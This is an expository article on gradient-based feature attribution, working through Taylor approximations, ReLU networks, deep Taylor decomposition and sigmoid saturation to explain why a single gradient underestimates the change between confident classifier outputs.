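# Why a single gradient cannot explain the difference between a confident "no" and a confident "yes" from a classifier

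## What a gradient explanation says about a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into "cat" and "not cat" or emails into spam and ordinary mail. Most modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from those parameters alone why the network made a particular prediction. Feature attribution is one way to explain a single prediction. It gives each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, a number for its part in the output. Dozens of attribution methods exist, and many of them start from the gradient, which lists how sensitive the output is to each feature.

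### Logits and probabilities

A classifier usually computes its output in two steps. The network first computes the logit, a score z that can be any real number. A fixed function then converts z into a probability between 0 and 1. With two categories, that function is normally the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns a logit of 0 into 0.5, a logit of 5 into 0.993 and a logit of −5 into 0.007. With many categories, the network computes one logit for each, and the softmax sets the probability of category c to exp(z_c) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. When there are only two categories, the softmax probability of one is the sigmoid of its logit minus the other's. Below, f is the output to be explained, either a logit or a probability.

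A toy spam filter will serve as an example. It has two features, the number of links in an email (x₁) and the number of words in capital letters (x₂), and its logit is linear:

z = 2·x₁ + 0.1·x₂ − 10

Email a has 1 link and 30 capitalised words, so z = 2 + 3 − 10 = −5 and the probability of spam is 0.007. Email b has 5 links and 50 capitalised words, so z = 10 + 5 − 10 = 5 and the probability is 0.993.

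### The gradient and the first-order formula

The gradient of f at an input x, written ∇f(x), is a list with one entry per feature. Each entry, called a partial derivative, is the rate at which f changes when only that feature changes by a very small amount. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a photograph of a cat, where changing one pixel slightly lowers the cat score from 96.5% to 96.4%. The change in the score divided by the change in the pixel approximates that pixel's partial derivative. Repeating this for every pixel would take one run of the network per pixel, plus one for the original image. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the output back through the layers, computes the whole gradient in one forward and one backward pass. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues,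 2024) lists this efficiency among the advantages of gradient methods, along with the fact that they don't require changing the network.

To get from sensitivities at one input to a statement about two inputs takes one more formula. Call the inputs the start point a and the end point b, and call δ = b − a the difference vector. The first-order Taylor approximation is

f(b) ≈ f(a) + ∇f(a)·(b − a)

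The dot product multiplies each partial derivative by that feature's change and adds up the products. The total, ∇f(a)·δ, is the first-order estimate of the change in output. Geometrically, the formula replaces the surface of f with its tangent plane at a. The spam filter's logit is already a plane, so the estimate is exact: 2·4 + 0.1·20 = 10, and the logit rises by 10, from −5 to 5. When f curves, the estimate differs from the true change by a remainder.

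### Three explanations from one formula

The simplest explanation is the gradient itself. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, defined the "explanation vector" of an input as the gradient of the probability of the positive class. A positive entry means that raising the feature a little would raise the probability, and the size of the entry gives the strength of the effect. They tried this on a classifier that predicts whether a compound causes mutations from counts of 142 molecular substructures. When they ranked the substructures by average gradient over 4,512 test compounds, nine of the ten known toxic ones came out near the top, and the five known detoxifying ones had a mean rank of 138. The gradients also revealed an exception that a single ranking for the whole data set would have hidden. Epoxides make most compounds mutagenic,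 but in almost all the steroids that contained one, the epoxide gradient was just below zero, which agrees with an established finding that steroids are immune to them.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the idea to deep image classifiers and showed the result as a picture, called a saliency map. The map's value at each pixel is the largest absolute derivative among that pixel's colour channels. With a colour-segmentation step added, the maps located objects with an error rate of 46.4% in a 2013 competition that the winner took with 29.9%, even though the network had learned only from image labels, without object positions. Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the logit, whereas Baehrens and colleagues had differentiated the probability, a difference that will be important later.

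Simonyan and colleagues motivated the saliency map with a linear model, where the size of a weight measures the importance of its pixel. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, used the same model to object to the saliency map. If f(x) = w·x plus a constant, the gradient is w for every image, so a photograph of a robin and one of a brick wall get identical maps. The spam filter's logit likewise has the gradient (2, 0.1) at email a, at email b and at an empty email. This gradient describes the filter correctly but contains no information about the email. A neural network's gradient does vary from image to image, but Fong and Vedaldi think this only reduces the problem.

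Their first repair was to ask what happens as parts of the image disappear. Multiply the image by a mask that holds a 1 for each pixel to keep and a 0 for each pixel to erase, and differentiate f with respect to the mask while every entry is still 1. The result for each pixel is its value times its partial derivative. This is gradient × input. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, had already read the same product as a first-order Taylor estimate of what would happen if the input were set to zero. The derivation takes one line: put the all-zero input in the place of the second point, so that the difference vector is −x, and rearrange to get

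f(x) − f(0) ≈ x₁·∂f/∂x₁ + x₂·∂f/∂x₂ + …

with the derivatives taken at x. For email a the two products are 2 and 3. They add up to 5, which is exactly the gap between the logit of email a (−5) and that of an empty email (−10). The order of the features has changed, too. Links have by far the larger derivative, but email a has only one of them, and its thirty capitalised words contribute more.

An attribution method has the property of completeness when its attributions add up to the actual change in output. Gradient × input has this property when f is linear. According to *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), it also has it for networks built from rectified linear units (which pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero), provided that no layer adds a constant, though most networks in practice do. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive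 Feature Attribution*, are therefore slightly too strict in saying that f must be linear.

The meaning of a zero input also depends on how the images are preprocessed. In raw pixel values, zero is black. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average training image from their network's inputs, so a zero input would be that average image. Mucsányi and colleagues note that with a black reference, the black pixels of a black camera can receive no attribution because they do not differ from the reference, although they very probably help the network to recognise the camera.

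The reference need not be zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which presented the attribution method DeepLIFT, lets the user choose a reference that suits the problem. Sarpong and Commey hold that every additive attribution method needs a reference point, whether or not its users state one. If the reference is an actual second input b, the first-order estimate splits into one product per feature, ∂f/∂xᵢ at a times (bᵢ − aᵢ), which is called gradient × difference. Between emails a and b, the four extra links account for 8 of the 10 points of logit, and the twenty extra capitalised words account for the other 2.

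| Explanation of the spam filter's logit | Links | Capitalised words | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map (gradient) | 2 | 0.1 | not a change in output |
| Gradient × input, email a | 2 | 3 | 5, the logit of a minus that of an empty email |
| Gradient × difference, a to b | 8 | 2 | 10, the logit of b minus that of a |

Changing an input's units changes the saliency map but not the products in the other two rows. If the filter counted capitalised words in tens, their weight would be 1 instead of 0.1, and links would look twice as influential as capitalised words in the saliency map instead of twenty times. Units cause less trouble with images, where all pixels share one scale, than with tables of mixed measurements.

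Gradient × difference is currently used on language models under the name attribution patching. The features there are activations, the numbers that a network's internal components pass on to later layers. *AtP* (2024) runs the model on two prompts, takes the difference between a component's activations, and multiplies it by the gradient of the output measure on one of the prompts. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of replacing each component's activation. Computing these effects exactly requires replacing one activation at a time and rerunning the rest of the network for each. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) and *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) still start from this estimate and aim to measure and correct its error.

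The product turns up so often for a mathematical reason. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) considers all attribution methods that meet three common requirements: completeness relative to a fixed reference, zero attribution for a feature that never affects the output, and attributions that add when models add. It proves that, for a smooth f, any such method equals gradient × difference plus a share of the remainder. If f is linear, the remainder is zero and the methods all agree. The methods therefore differ only in how they divide up the part of the change that the straight-line approximation leaves out.

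### A small change here, or the whole change from a to b?

The table mixes answers to two questions: what a small change at a given point would do, and which features account for the change from a to b.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use an investment example to distinguish how sensitive an output is to an input from how much that input contributes to it. An investor's capital after ten years is C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. The gradient, (1.05, 10), shows that an extra dollar would add more to the capital if put into x₂. But if the investor began with $100,000 in x₁ and $1,000 in x₂, then $105,000 of the final $115,000 came from x₁ and only $10,000 from x₂. Both rankings are correct because the first compares the effect of an extra dollar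 and the second compares the sources of the final capital. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* makes the same distinction for images, where a sensitivity map shows what would make an image more or less of a car rather than what makes it a car.

Anyone constructing adversarial perturbations, which Ancona and colleagues describe as minimal alterations to an input that cause a disruptive change in the output, needs exactly the local sensitivities. So it seems a little harsh of Mucsányi and colleagues to call the local question "oddly artificial" because hardly anyone wants to know why a network gave its verdict on this image instead of on an imperceptibly different one. Baehrens and colleagues had chemists in mind who want to know how to modify a promising drug compound. But a chemist adds a whole substructure, so even in that case the reader uses a local sensitivity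 to forecast a finite change, and it is easy to do this without noticing.

The gradient is by definition the answer to the local question wherever f has a gradient. It is an answer to the comparison question only if f is nearly straight along the line from a to b. The true change in f depends on the slope along that whole line, but the first-order estimate uses only the slope at a. Curvature elsewhere does not affect the estimate's accuracy. For the split among features to be right as well, each partial derivative must stay nearly constant along the line, not just their weighted total.

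Baehrens and colleagues tested this informally on 16-by-16-pixel images of handwritten digits. They computed the explanation vector of a "2" or an "8", then moved the image along it in equal steps towards the other class without recomputing the gradient. Some 2s turned into 8s as the missing strokes filled in, but other digits never reached the other class. Baehrens and colleagues suspected that the 8s that failed had started inside the cluster of 8s, far from any 2.

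Emails a and b are a pair of this kind. If f is the probability of spam, then f(a) is near 0 and f(b) is near 1, and the comparison question is which features account for the rise of almost 1. The filter's logit changes linearly from a to b, but its probability does not. Baehrens and colleagues acknowledged that the gradient gives no meaningful explanation where a class probability is flat over a region. They proposed using second derivatives in that case, but this does not solve the problem.

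## Why the linear approximation holds only near its point

The spam filter's logit is linear, but few functions are. For nonlinear functions, we can use calculus to find where the remainder comes from and how large it can get.

### The remainder and its bound

Move in a straight line from the start point a to the end point b, and let t be the fraction of the way covered, so that the current position is a + tδ. The output changes there at the rate ∇f(a + tδ)·δ per unit of t. Adding up these rates over the whole line gives the true change:

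f(b) − f(a) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(a + tδ)·δ dt

The first-order estimate uses the gradient at a for the entire line. Subtracting it leaves the remainder R:

R = ∫₀¹ [∇f(a + tδ) − ∇f(a)]·δ dt

The square bracket holds the difference between the gradient at the current position and the gradient at the start.

To get a bound from this, suppose that the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance along the segment. Write ‖δ‖ for the length of the difference vector. After a fraction t of the way, the distance covered is t‖δ‖, so the bracket has length at most L·t‖δ‖, and its dot product with δ is at most L·t‖δ‖². The average of t between 0 and 1 is one half, which gives

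|R| ≤ ½·L·‖δ‖²

The error bound depends on the square of the distance, so doubling the distance can quadruple the error. For f(x) = x², the error equals the bound. The slope at x = 1 is 2, and L is 2. A step from 1 to 2 raises f by 3, but the linear estimate is 2, so the error is 1. A step from 1 to 3 raises f by 8, but the estimate is 4, so the error is 4. The estimate doubles while the error quadruples, so the error grows from half the estimate to the same size as the estimate. With other functions, a longer segment may also include regions of stronger curvature, which would raise L.

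In *GAUGE*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) study a classifier that combines sources such as images and text. They use a single backward pass to score each piece of evidence, estimating how much the output would change if a vector of zeros replaced that piece. They prove that the true effect is at most the score plus ½·H·‖d‖², where d is the difference between the original vector and its replacement, and H is an upper bound on the curvature between them. A low score therefore guarantees a small effect only if the second term is also small, and the backward pass does not compute H.

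A large bound doesn't prove that the error is large. For f(x) = 1 − cos x between 0 and 2π, the slope at 0 is zero, so the first-order estimate of the change is zero. The true change is also zero because the curve rises and comes back down, yet L is 1 and the bound is ½·(2π)², or about 19.7. The spam filter's probability, as a function of the logit alone, is another example. Between logits of −5 and 5, the bound is 4.8, although no probability can change by more than 1. To find out whether a particular estimate is bad, one has to look at f somewhere other than a.

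### Networks made of straight pieces

Many networks are built from linear layers and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, x). Such a network is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions, and f is exactly linear within each one, so the second derivative is zero almost everywhere. The first-order estimate can still be wrong, because the gradient jumps at the border between two regions. The bound requires a gradient that changes gradually, so it does not apply here with L = 0.

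A single unit with a bias of −1 shows why the linear approximation holds only near its point. Its output, h(x) = max(0, x − 1), is zero up to x = 1 and then rises with slope 1.

| Start and end point | Slope at start | First-order estimate | True change | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1.5 | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3 to 0 | 1 | −3 | −2 | 1 |
| 0 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

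The first step stays inside one piece, so the estimate is exact. The next two steps run between the same two points in opposite directions. Their estimated changes have sizes 3 and 0, but the true size is 2. The step in the last row is short, but it crosses the bend, so the estimate misses the whole change. The slope at 0.9 doesn't indicate that a bend is close. The integral for R is still valid here. From 0 to 3, the slope is 0 for a third of the distance and 1 for the other two thirds, so R = 3 × ⅔ = 2.

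*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) defines an input's linear region as the set of points that have the same gradient as the input and can be reached from it without passing through points with a different gradient. Outside that region, the error of the linear approximation is at most 2K‖δ‖, where δ is the step from the input and K is the length of the network's steepest gradient, which exists because a ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces. The paper's claim that nothing bounds the error there is therefore slightly too strong. But the bound shrinks only in proportion to the step, so it doesn't guarantee that the approximation is reliable even for a short step. The paper adds that the number of regions grows exponentially with the network's depth in the worst case, which can make the region around any one input very small.

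Smoothing the ReLU's bend makes L finite again but doesn't help much, because L can still be very large. The more closely the smooth curve follows the ReLU, the faster its slope has to change near the bend, and the larger L becomes.

### Expanding around a root point

Taylor decomposition is an attribution method that tries to live within these limits by choosing the second point carefully. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, consider an output that is positive when an object is present and zero when it is absent. They look for a root point x̃, an input with f(x̃) = 0, and expand around it:

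f(x) = 0 + Σ ∂f/∂xₚ (at x̃) · (xₚ − x̃ₚ) + ε

Each term in the sum is the "relevance" of one pixel p, and ε is the remainder. The sum is gradient × difference, with the root x̃ as the start point and the image x as the end point. In the paper's illustration, x is a picture of a building and x̃ is the same picture with the building blurred. The two differ only in the building, so the sky and the trees get no relevance.

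The root should be close to the image for two reasons. As that illustration shows, a distant root would also differ from the image in the surroundings, which would then receive some of the relevance. Also, ε can grow with the square of the distance. Montavon and colleagues leave ε out of the heatmap because most of its terms involve several pixels and are hard to divide among them. As a result, the relevances add up to the output only when ε is zero.

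A reference point can also be too close to x. If it is only a tiny step away, the approximation is nearly perfect, but f there is almost as large as f(x), so the relevances account for almost none of the output. Montavon and colleagues show that the squared gradient, an older measure of pixel importance, amounts to an expansion of this kind. Explaining the whole output requires a reference point where the object is gone, and that point may be too far from x for the linear approximation to hold.

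Confident "no" answers raise a further difficulty if f can never fall below zero. Any root of f is then a minimum, and a smooth function has a zero gradient at a minimum, so every relevance would be zero. A ReLU avoids this only because it has a sharp bend, where one may choose the slope of the rising side. In the example above, expanding h around x = 0 explains none of the output of 2 at x = 3, although h(0) is zero. Expanding around x = 1 with the slope of the rising side gives 1 × (3 − 1) = 2, which is the full output.

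Finding the nearest root of a whole network requires a slow search that may fail. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore makes many small expansions instead of one large one. It takes the output as the total relevance and works backwards through the layers. At each neuron, it treats the relevance as a function of the activations in the layer below, picks a root of that function, and divides the relevance among those activations. Each lower neuron adds up what it receives and passes it on, until the relevance reaches the pixels.

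A neuron that computes max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 3 for the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. The nearest root is (−0.2, 1.4), and expanding there gives x₁ a relevance of 2.4 and x₂ a relevance of 0.6. This is the w² rule, named because the shares are proportional to the squared weights. But if the inputs are ReLU outputs, x₁ cannot be −0.2. The z⁺ rule instead shrinks the inputs with positive weights (here both of them) until the output reaches zero at (0.25, 0.5), which gives each input a relevance of 1.5. Both expansions are exact, since the neuron is linear on its rising side, and both sets of relevances add up to 3. Yet x₁ is four times as relevant as x₂ under the w² rule and equally relevant under the z⁺ rule.

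Montavon and colleagues tested the layer-by-layer rules on pairs of handwritten digits placed side by side. A network with 400 hidden neurons had to output 100 if one of the digits was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. A single expansion of the whole network, around a nearby point where the output was below a tenth of its original value, lost a large fraction of the relevance. The layer-by-layer rules preserved the total, as Montavon and colleagues had proved they would for this kind of network. The test shows that the single expansion left a substantial remainder, but it can't show that the layer-by-layer split is correct because, as they point out, giving every pixel an equal share of the output, or giving all of it to the first pixel, also preserves the total.

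### The dispute over the choice of roots

Deep Taylor decomposition became the main theoretical justification for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that pass relevance backwards by fixed rules. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found that many such methods gave explanations that did not depend on the parameters of a network's later layers. Sixt and Landgraf then looked for the cause in the theory, and their main objections concern the roots, the points around which it takes its Taylor expansions.

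They first prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge the area in which a root may lie. Each layer's root must lie in the same linear region of the rest of the network as the activations it explains, and the usual rules don't enforce this. They checked 1,000 random inputs to a small three-layer network with random weights. Under one common rule, only 38.7% of the roots had the same gradient as the input. Separate regions can have equal gradients, so the share of valid roots may be even lower. Some roots produced exactly the same network output as the original input, so the move from root to input could not explain that output. Results from an untrained network are enough to refute a general guarantee, but they don't show how often the problem arises in trained networks.

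The other objection concerns whether the roots move with the layer's input. Sixt and Landgraf prove that if each root stays fixed when the input changes slightly, the whole procedure reduces to the network's ordinary gradient at the input, multiplied by the difference between input and root. With the root at zero, this is gradient × input, the method that deep Taylor decomposition was meant to improve on. If the roots do move with the input, the relevances also depend on how fast they move. The theory places no limit on that rate, so a suitable choice of roots can justify any explanation. Some of this freedom is visible in the small neuron above, where moving only x₁ puts the root at (−0.5, 2) and gives x₁ all 3 units of relevance. In practice, users of LRP pick from a short list of rules instead of inventing roots, but those rules have to be justified by tests because Taylor's theorem does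 not single them out.

Sixt and Landgraf think smooth activation functions would not fix the theory. These functions would allow roots anywhere, but a good approximation might need an unreasonable number of higher-order terms, and each layer's expansion would add another order of derivatives.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), including Montavon, defend LRP against a different criticism in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, published the same month. They dispute the test in which one randomises a network's later layers and expects the explanation to change. They prove that random noise can get excellent scores on the usual version of this test, and they show that randomising the later layers leaves many activation patterns in place, so a faithful explanation should stay partly the same. In their experiments, which blurred parts of an image and measured the effect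 on the output, several LRP variants did substantially better than gradient × input. This is a good reason not to discard LRP because of the randomisation test alone, but it does not make the roots valid, and Sixt and Landgraf's proofs do not rely on that test.

Recent work has not settled which reference to use. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) moves the reference points along a line using a setting between 0 and 1. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses rules from AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, the networks behind language models. Its derivation puts the higher-order error into a bias term, then drops that term as a constant that carries no information about the input. This is doubtful because the integral for R shows that the error depends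 on where the input lies relative to the reference.

Removing each feature in turn and measuring the change in output tests such rules against finite changes. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) did this with the language model BERT on two collections of film reviews. AttnLRP, which uses Taylor expansion to propagate relevance through the attention weights, agreed less well with the measured changes than a simpler variant that treats those weights as constants. The Taylor-based rule could still help in the earlier layers.

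### How far away is the decision boundary?

An older experiment measured how quickly the straight-line approximation fails at predicting a change of verdict. Let g be the difference between a classifier's outputs for two classes, so that g = 0 on the decision boundary. If g were linear, the nearest boundary point would lie in the direction of the gradient or directly opposite, at a distance of |g(x)| / ‖∇g(x)‖. This formula is exact for the spam filter. Email b has a logit of 5 and a gradient of length 2.0, so the boundary is about 2.5 away.

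In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) compared such first-order estimates with boundary points they had located. They trained a network with 12 hidden layers to tell ships from planes, using 200 numbers that summarised each small photograph. The network's activation function was smooth, so the errors in the estimates came from gradual curvature, not from jumps between linear pieces. For each image, they searched for the closest "flip point", where the two classes score equally. The search can't guarantee finding the closest point, but several algorithms almost always agreed.

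When the boundary was less than 0.01 away, the first-order estimate of the distance was too small by a factor of about 2. At larger distances it was too small by a larger factor, sometimes 20 or more. The angle between the gradient and the direction of the closest flip point tended to grow with distance.

The gradient's direction was still much more useful than the estimated length. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary followed it until the verdict changed, the distance was on average only 1.06 times that to the closest flip point. In 7% of cases, the line left the range of valid images before the verdict changed. The direction is therefore adequate for judging how easily the verdict flips, but less reliable for identifying which features flip it, because two routes of nearly equal length can change quite different features.

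For 11% of pairs of test images that the network correctly classified as ships, the straight line between the two images passed outside the "ship" region. Both ends of such a line are classified as ships, but the output between them falls and rises again, much like the cosine curve above.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary define the boundary by equal softmax scores, but they do not state whether they differentiated those scores or the logits to get the estimate. The choice can change the result greatly. If a sigmoid gives the probability and the logit is 6, the probability is 0.9975 and its slope is 0.002467. At that slope, the probability would take 0.4975 / 0.002467, or about 202, logit units to fall to 0.5, but the true distance is 6.

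This error is in the opposite direction to Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's, whose estimated distance was too short. An estimate is too short when the output is steeper at the image than its average slope on the way to the boundary, and too long when it is flatter. A sigmoid, or a softmax over two classes, can only lengthen the estimate compared with one based on the logit. So whichever output they differentiated, the logit itself must have been curved.

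## What happens to the gradient when one output is near 0 and the other near 1

The sigmoid flattens as the probability approaches 0 or 1. This alone can make the first-order estimate badly wrong when one input gets a confident "no" and the other a confident "yes". To isolate this error, we assume that the logit changes linearly between the two inputs, as it does in the spam filter. Derivations below that cite no source are original calculations from the sigmoid's formula.

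### The slope at a confident answer

Write p for the probability σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Its derivative is e^(−z) / (1 + e^(−z))², which is the product of 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) and e^(−z) / (1 + e^(−z)). The first factor is p and the second is 1 − p, so

dp/dz = p(1 − p)

The sigmoid's slope reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5 and falls towards zero on both sides. When p is near 0 or 1, the slope nearly equals the smaller of p and 1 − p. It is therefore about 0.0025 per unit of logit whether the classifier gives a probability of 0.0025 or 0.9975.

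By the chain rule, the partial derivative of the probability with respect to each feature is p(1 − p) times the partial derivative of the logit. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan et al., 2020) finds the same factor in the gradient of a softmax score and notes that it approaches 0 as the score approaches 1. The factor also approaches 0 as the score approaches 0, so it is close to 0 for both the confident "no" and the confident "yes".

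If the logit is −6 at the start point and 6 at the end point, the probability rises from 0.0025 to 0.9975, a change of 0.995. The slope of the probability with respect to the logit is 0.00247 at the start point. Since the logit rises by 12, the first-order estimate of the change is 12 × 0.00247 = 0.030, about 3% of the true change.

Nearly all of the rise happens away from the two points where the gradients are measured. The probability rises by only 0.045 in the first quarter of the range, from −6 to −3. The middle half, from −3 to 3, accounts for 91% of the total rise.

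Gradient × difference does slightly better on the spam filter because the logits are −5 and 5. The slope of the sigmoid at email a is 0.00665, so gradient × difference for the probability assigns 0.053 to the four extra links and 0.013 to the twenty extra capitalised words. These add up to 0.066, but the probability rises by 0.987. The ratio between the two contributions is still 4 to 1, as it was for the logit, because both are multiplied by the same slope.

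### How the error grows with confidence

For a pair of logits −L and L, the share of the true change that the estimate recovers has a simple formula. Let p be the probability at L, so that the probability at −L is 1 − p. The true change is p − (1 − p), and the estimate is 2L·p(1 − p). Their ratio is

2L·p(1 − p) / [p − (1 − p)]

Divide the top and bottom by p(1 − p). The top becomes 2L, and the bottom becomes 1/(1 − p) − 1/p. Since 1/(1 − p) = 1 + e^L and 1/p = 1 + e^(−L), the bottom is e^L − e^(−L), which is twice the hyperbolic sine of L. So

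estimate / true change = L / sinh L

| Logits | Probabilities | True change | First-order estimate | Estimate as a share of the true change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0.269 and 0.731 | 0.462 | 0.393 | 85% |
| −2 and 2 | 0.119 and 0.881 | 0.762 | 0.420 | 55% |
| −3 and 3 | 0.047 and 0.953 | 0.905 | 0.271 | 30% |
| −4 and 4 | 0.018 and 0.982 | 0.964 | 0.141 | 15% |
| −5 and 5 | 0.007 and 0.993 | 0.987 | 0.066 | 7% |
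| −6 and 6 | 0.0025 and 0.9975 | 0.995 | 0.030 | 3% |

The gradient estimate is good when the classifier is unsure about both inputs. It recovers 96% of the change between probabilities of 0.38 and 0.62. But when the two logits are −L and L, the share it recovers is roughly 2L·e^(−L) for large L, so the share shrinks almost exponentially as L grows. It is 1.4% for outputs of 0.001 and 0.999, and 0.18% for outputs of 0.0001 and 0.9999.

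For a symmetric pair, the estimate peaks at about 0.45, when L ≈ 1.54 and the probabilities are 0.18 and 0.82. Moving the inputs further apart than that raises the true change but lowers the estimate. Someone who compared pairs by their first-order estimates would conclude that the classifier distinguishes the −4 and 4 pair much less sharply than the −2 and 2 pair, when it actually distinguishes the −4 and 4 pair more sharply.

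### Checking the other end, or the middle

For a symmetric pair of outputs, the gradient at the end point equals the gradient at the starting point, because swapping p and 1 − p leaves p(1 − p) unchanged. Both ends give a slope of 0.00247 and an estimate of 0.030, and averaging the two slopes changes neither number. This agreement comes from the symmetry of the sigmoid, so it does not confirm the estimate.

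When the two logits are not symmetric around 0, the slopes at the two ends give different estimates of the change in probability. Between logits of −6 and 3, the probability rises by 0.950, but extrapolating from the slope at −6 gives a rise of 0.022, and extrapolating from the slope at 3 gives 0.407. The disagreement is a useful warning that the estimates are unreliable, but both are too low, so no weighted average of them can be right.

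The slope at the midpoint overestimates the change. It is 0.25 at a logit of 0, and extrapolating it from −6 to 6 gives a rise in probability of 12 × 0.25 = 3.0. This is about three times the true change, and a probability can't change by more than 1. The midpoint is the steepest point on the curve, so its slope is no more typical of the whole range than the slopes at the ends.

The slope at some point on the line must equal the average slope, which is 0.995 / 12 = 0.083. The sigmoid has this slope at logits of about −2.3 and 2.3. But finding these points requires already knowing the true change in output, and they move when the ends of the line move. Averaging the gradient over many points along the line avoids the need to find them.

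### Adding more Taylor terms

The first-order estimate is only the first term of a Taylor series, so another obvious repair is to add the next few. The second-order term uses the rate at which the slope is changing, the third-order term uses the rate at which that rate is changing, and so on. Starting from a logit of −6, the predicted rise in probability at a logit of 6 is:

| Highest order included | Predicted rise (true rise: 0.995) |
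|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 2.96 |
| 5 | 7.70 |
| 8 | 39.4 |
| 10 | −16.4 |

The third-order prediction comes close only by coincidence. The same sum predicts a rise of 1.46 between −5 and 5 and of 0.52 between −7 and 7, although the true rise is close to 1 in both cases. For each order from the second upwards, the prediction is near 1 for some choice of L.

The second-order term is still somewhat useful as a warning. At −6 it is about six times as large as the first-order term. *When Attribution Patching Lies* uses this ratio to flag untrustworthy first-order estimates, but notes that a single second-order step can overshoot when the change is large. Here it undershoots, giving about a fifth of the true change.

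The early terms grow so fast because the sigmoid is almost an exponential near −6. At −6, e^(−z) is about 403, so the 1 in the denominator of 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) hardly matters, and p is within 0.25% of e^z. But e^z reaches about 403 at a logit of 6, while p stays below 1. The first few derivatives at −6 mostly reflect the exponential growth and very little of the levelling off that keeps p below 1.

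Adding more terms does not help, because the series diverges at that distance. Sao (2026) introduces the problem in *Ghosts of Softmax* with a simpler function, f(x) = 1/(x + a), where a is positive. For a = 1, f(2) = 1/3, but the Taylor series around 0 gives 1, then −1, then 3, then −5 at x = 2, and the error grows with every further term. The function divides by zero at x = −1, which limits the series to a distance of 1 from 0 in both directions, even though the function is smooth at all positive x.

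The sigmoid's denominator, 1 + e^(−z), is greater than 1 for every real logit z, so it is never zero. But the rule about breakdowns also covers complex numbers, which have the form x + iy, where i is the square root of −1. Because e^(iπ) = −1 (Euler's identity), the denominator is zero at z = iπ and z = −iπ. *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions* (2026) lists all such points, which are the odd multiples of iπ.

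Complex numbers form a plane, with the real logits along one axis and the multiples of i along the other. The nearest breakdown to −L is at iπ or −iπ, which is L away along one axis and π away along the other. By Pythagoras, the series around −L converges only up to a distance of

√(L² + π²)

This distance is the radius of convergence. Sao proves the same formula for log(1 + e^z), which appears in the training loss of a two-class classifier. The sigmoid is the derivative of that function, and differentiating a series does not change its radius. *Finite size effects in the correlation structure of stochastic neural networks* (2013) had earlier derived the radius of π at a logit of 0 and computed it numerically elsewhere. The radius grows as the logit moves away from 0 because the starting point is further from iπ and −iπ. The paper found this growth, but called it reasonable because the sigmoid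 becomes flat there.

The end point is 2L away, so the Taylor series converges there only if 2L is less than √(L² + π²). Squaring both sides and rearranging gives 3L² < π², or L < π/√3 ≈ 1.81. At that limit, the two probabilities are about 0.14 and 0.86. For any symmetric pair more confident than that, no number of Taylor terms at one end gives the output at the other.

The series centered at a logit of −6 has a radius of convergence of 6.77, so it converges up to a logit of 0.77 (a probability of 0.68), just past the midpoint. Starting further out doesn't help, because the radius is then barely more than the distance L to the midpoint. Convergence may also be slow near the limit.

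Sao draws a related conclusion about training, where the flat loss on confident examples can make large steps look safe. Its curvature is p(1 − p), which shrinks roughly like e^(−L), but the radius of convergence grows only about as fast as L. Flatness can mislead in the same way when comparing two inputs. Going from L = 3 to L = 6 makes the starting point 18 times flatter, but the radius grows only from 4.3 to 6.8, while the distance to the other end doubles from 6 to 12.

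All this assumes, as Sao's formula does, that the logit is linear along the path. If the logit curves, the radius of convergence can be larger or smaller. If the network contains ReLUs, a Taylor series does not describe the function beyond the next kink.

### One flat end or two

Explanations of saturation often use a function that is flat at only one end. Sarpong and Commey use f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1. The slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so a gradient computed there makes the feature look nearly irrelevant. But the slope at x = 0 is 5, about 148 times as large, so computing the gradient at both ends makes the problem hard to miss.

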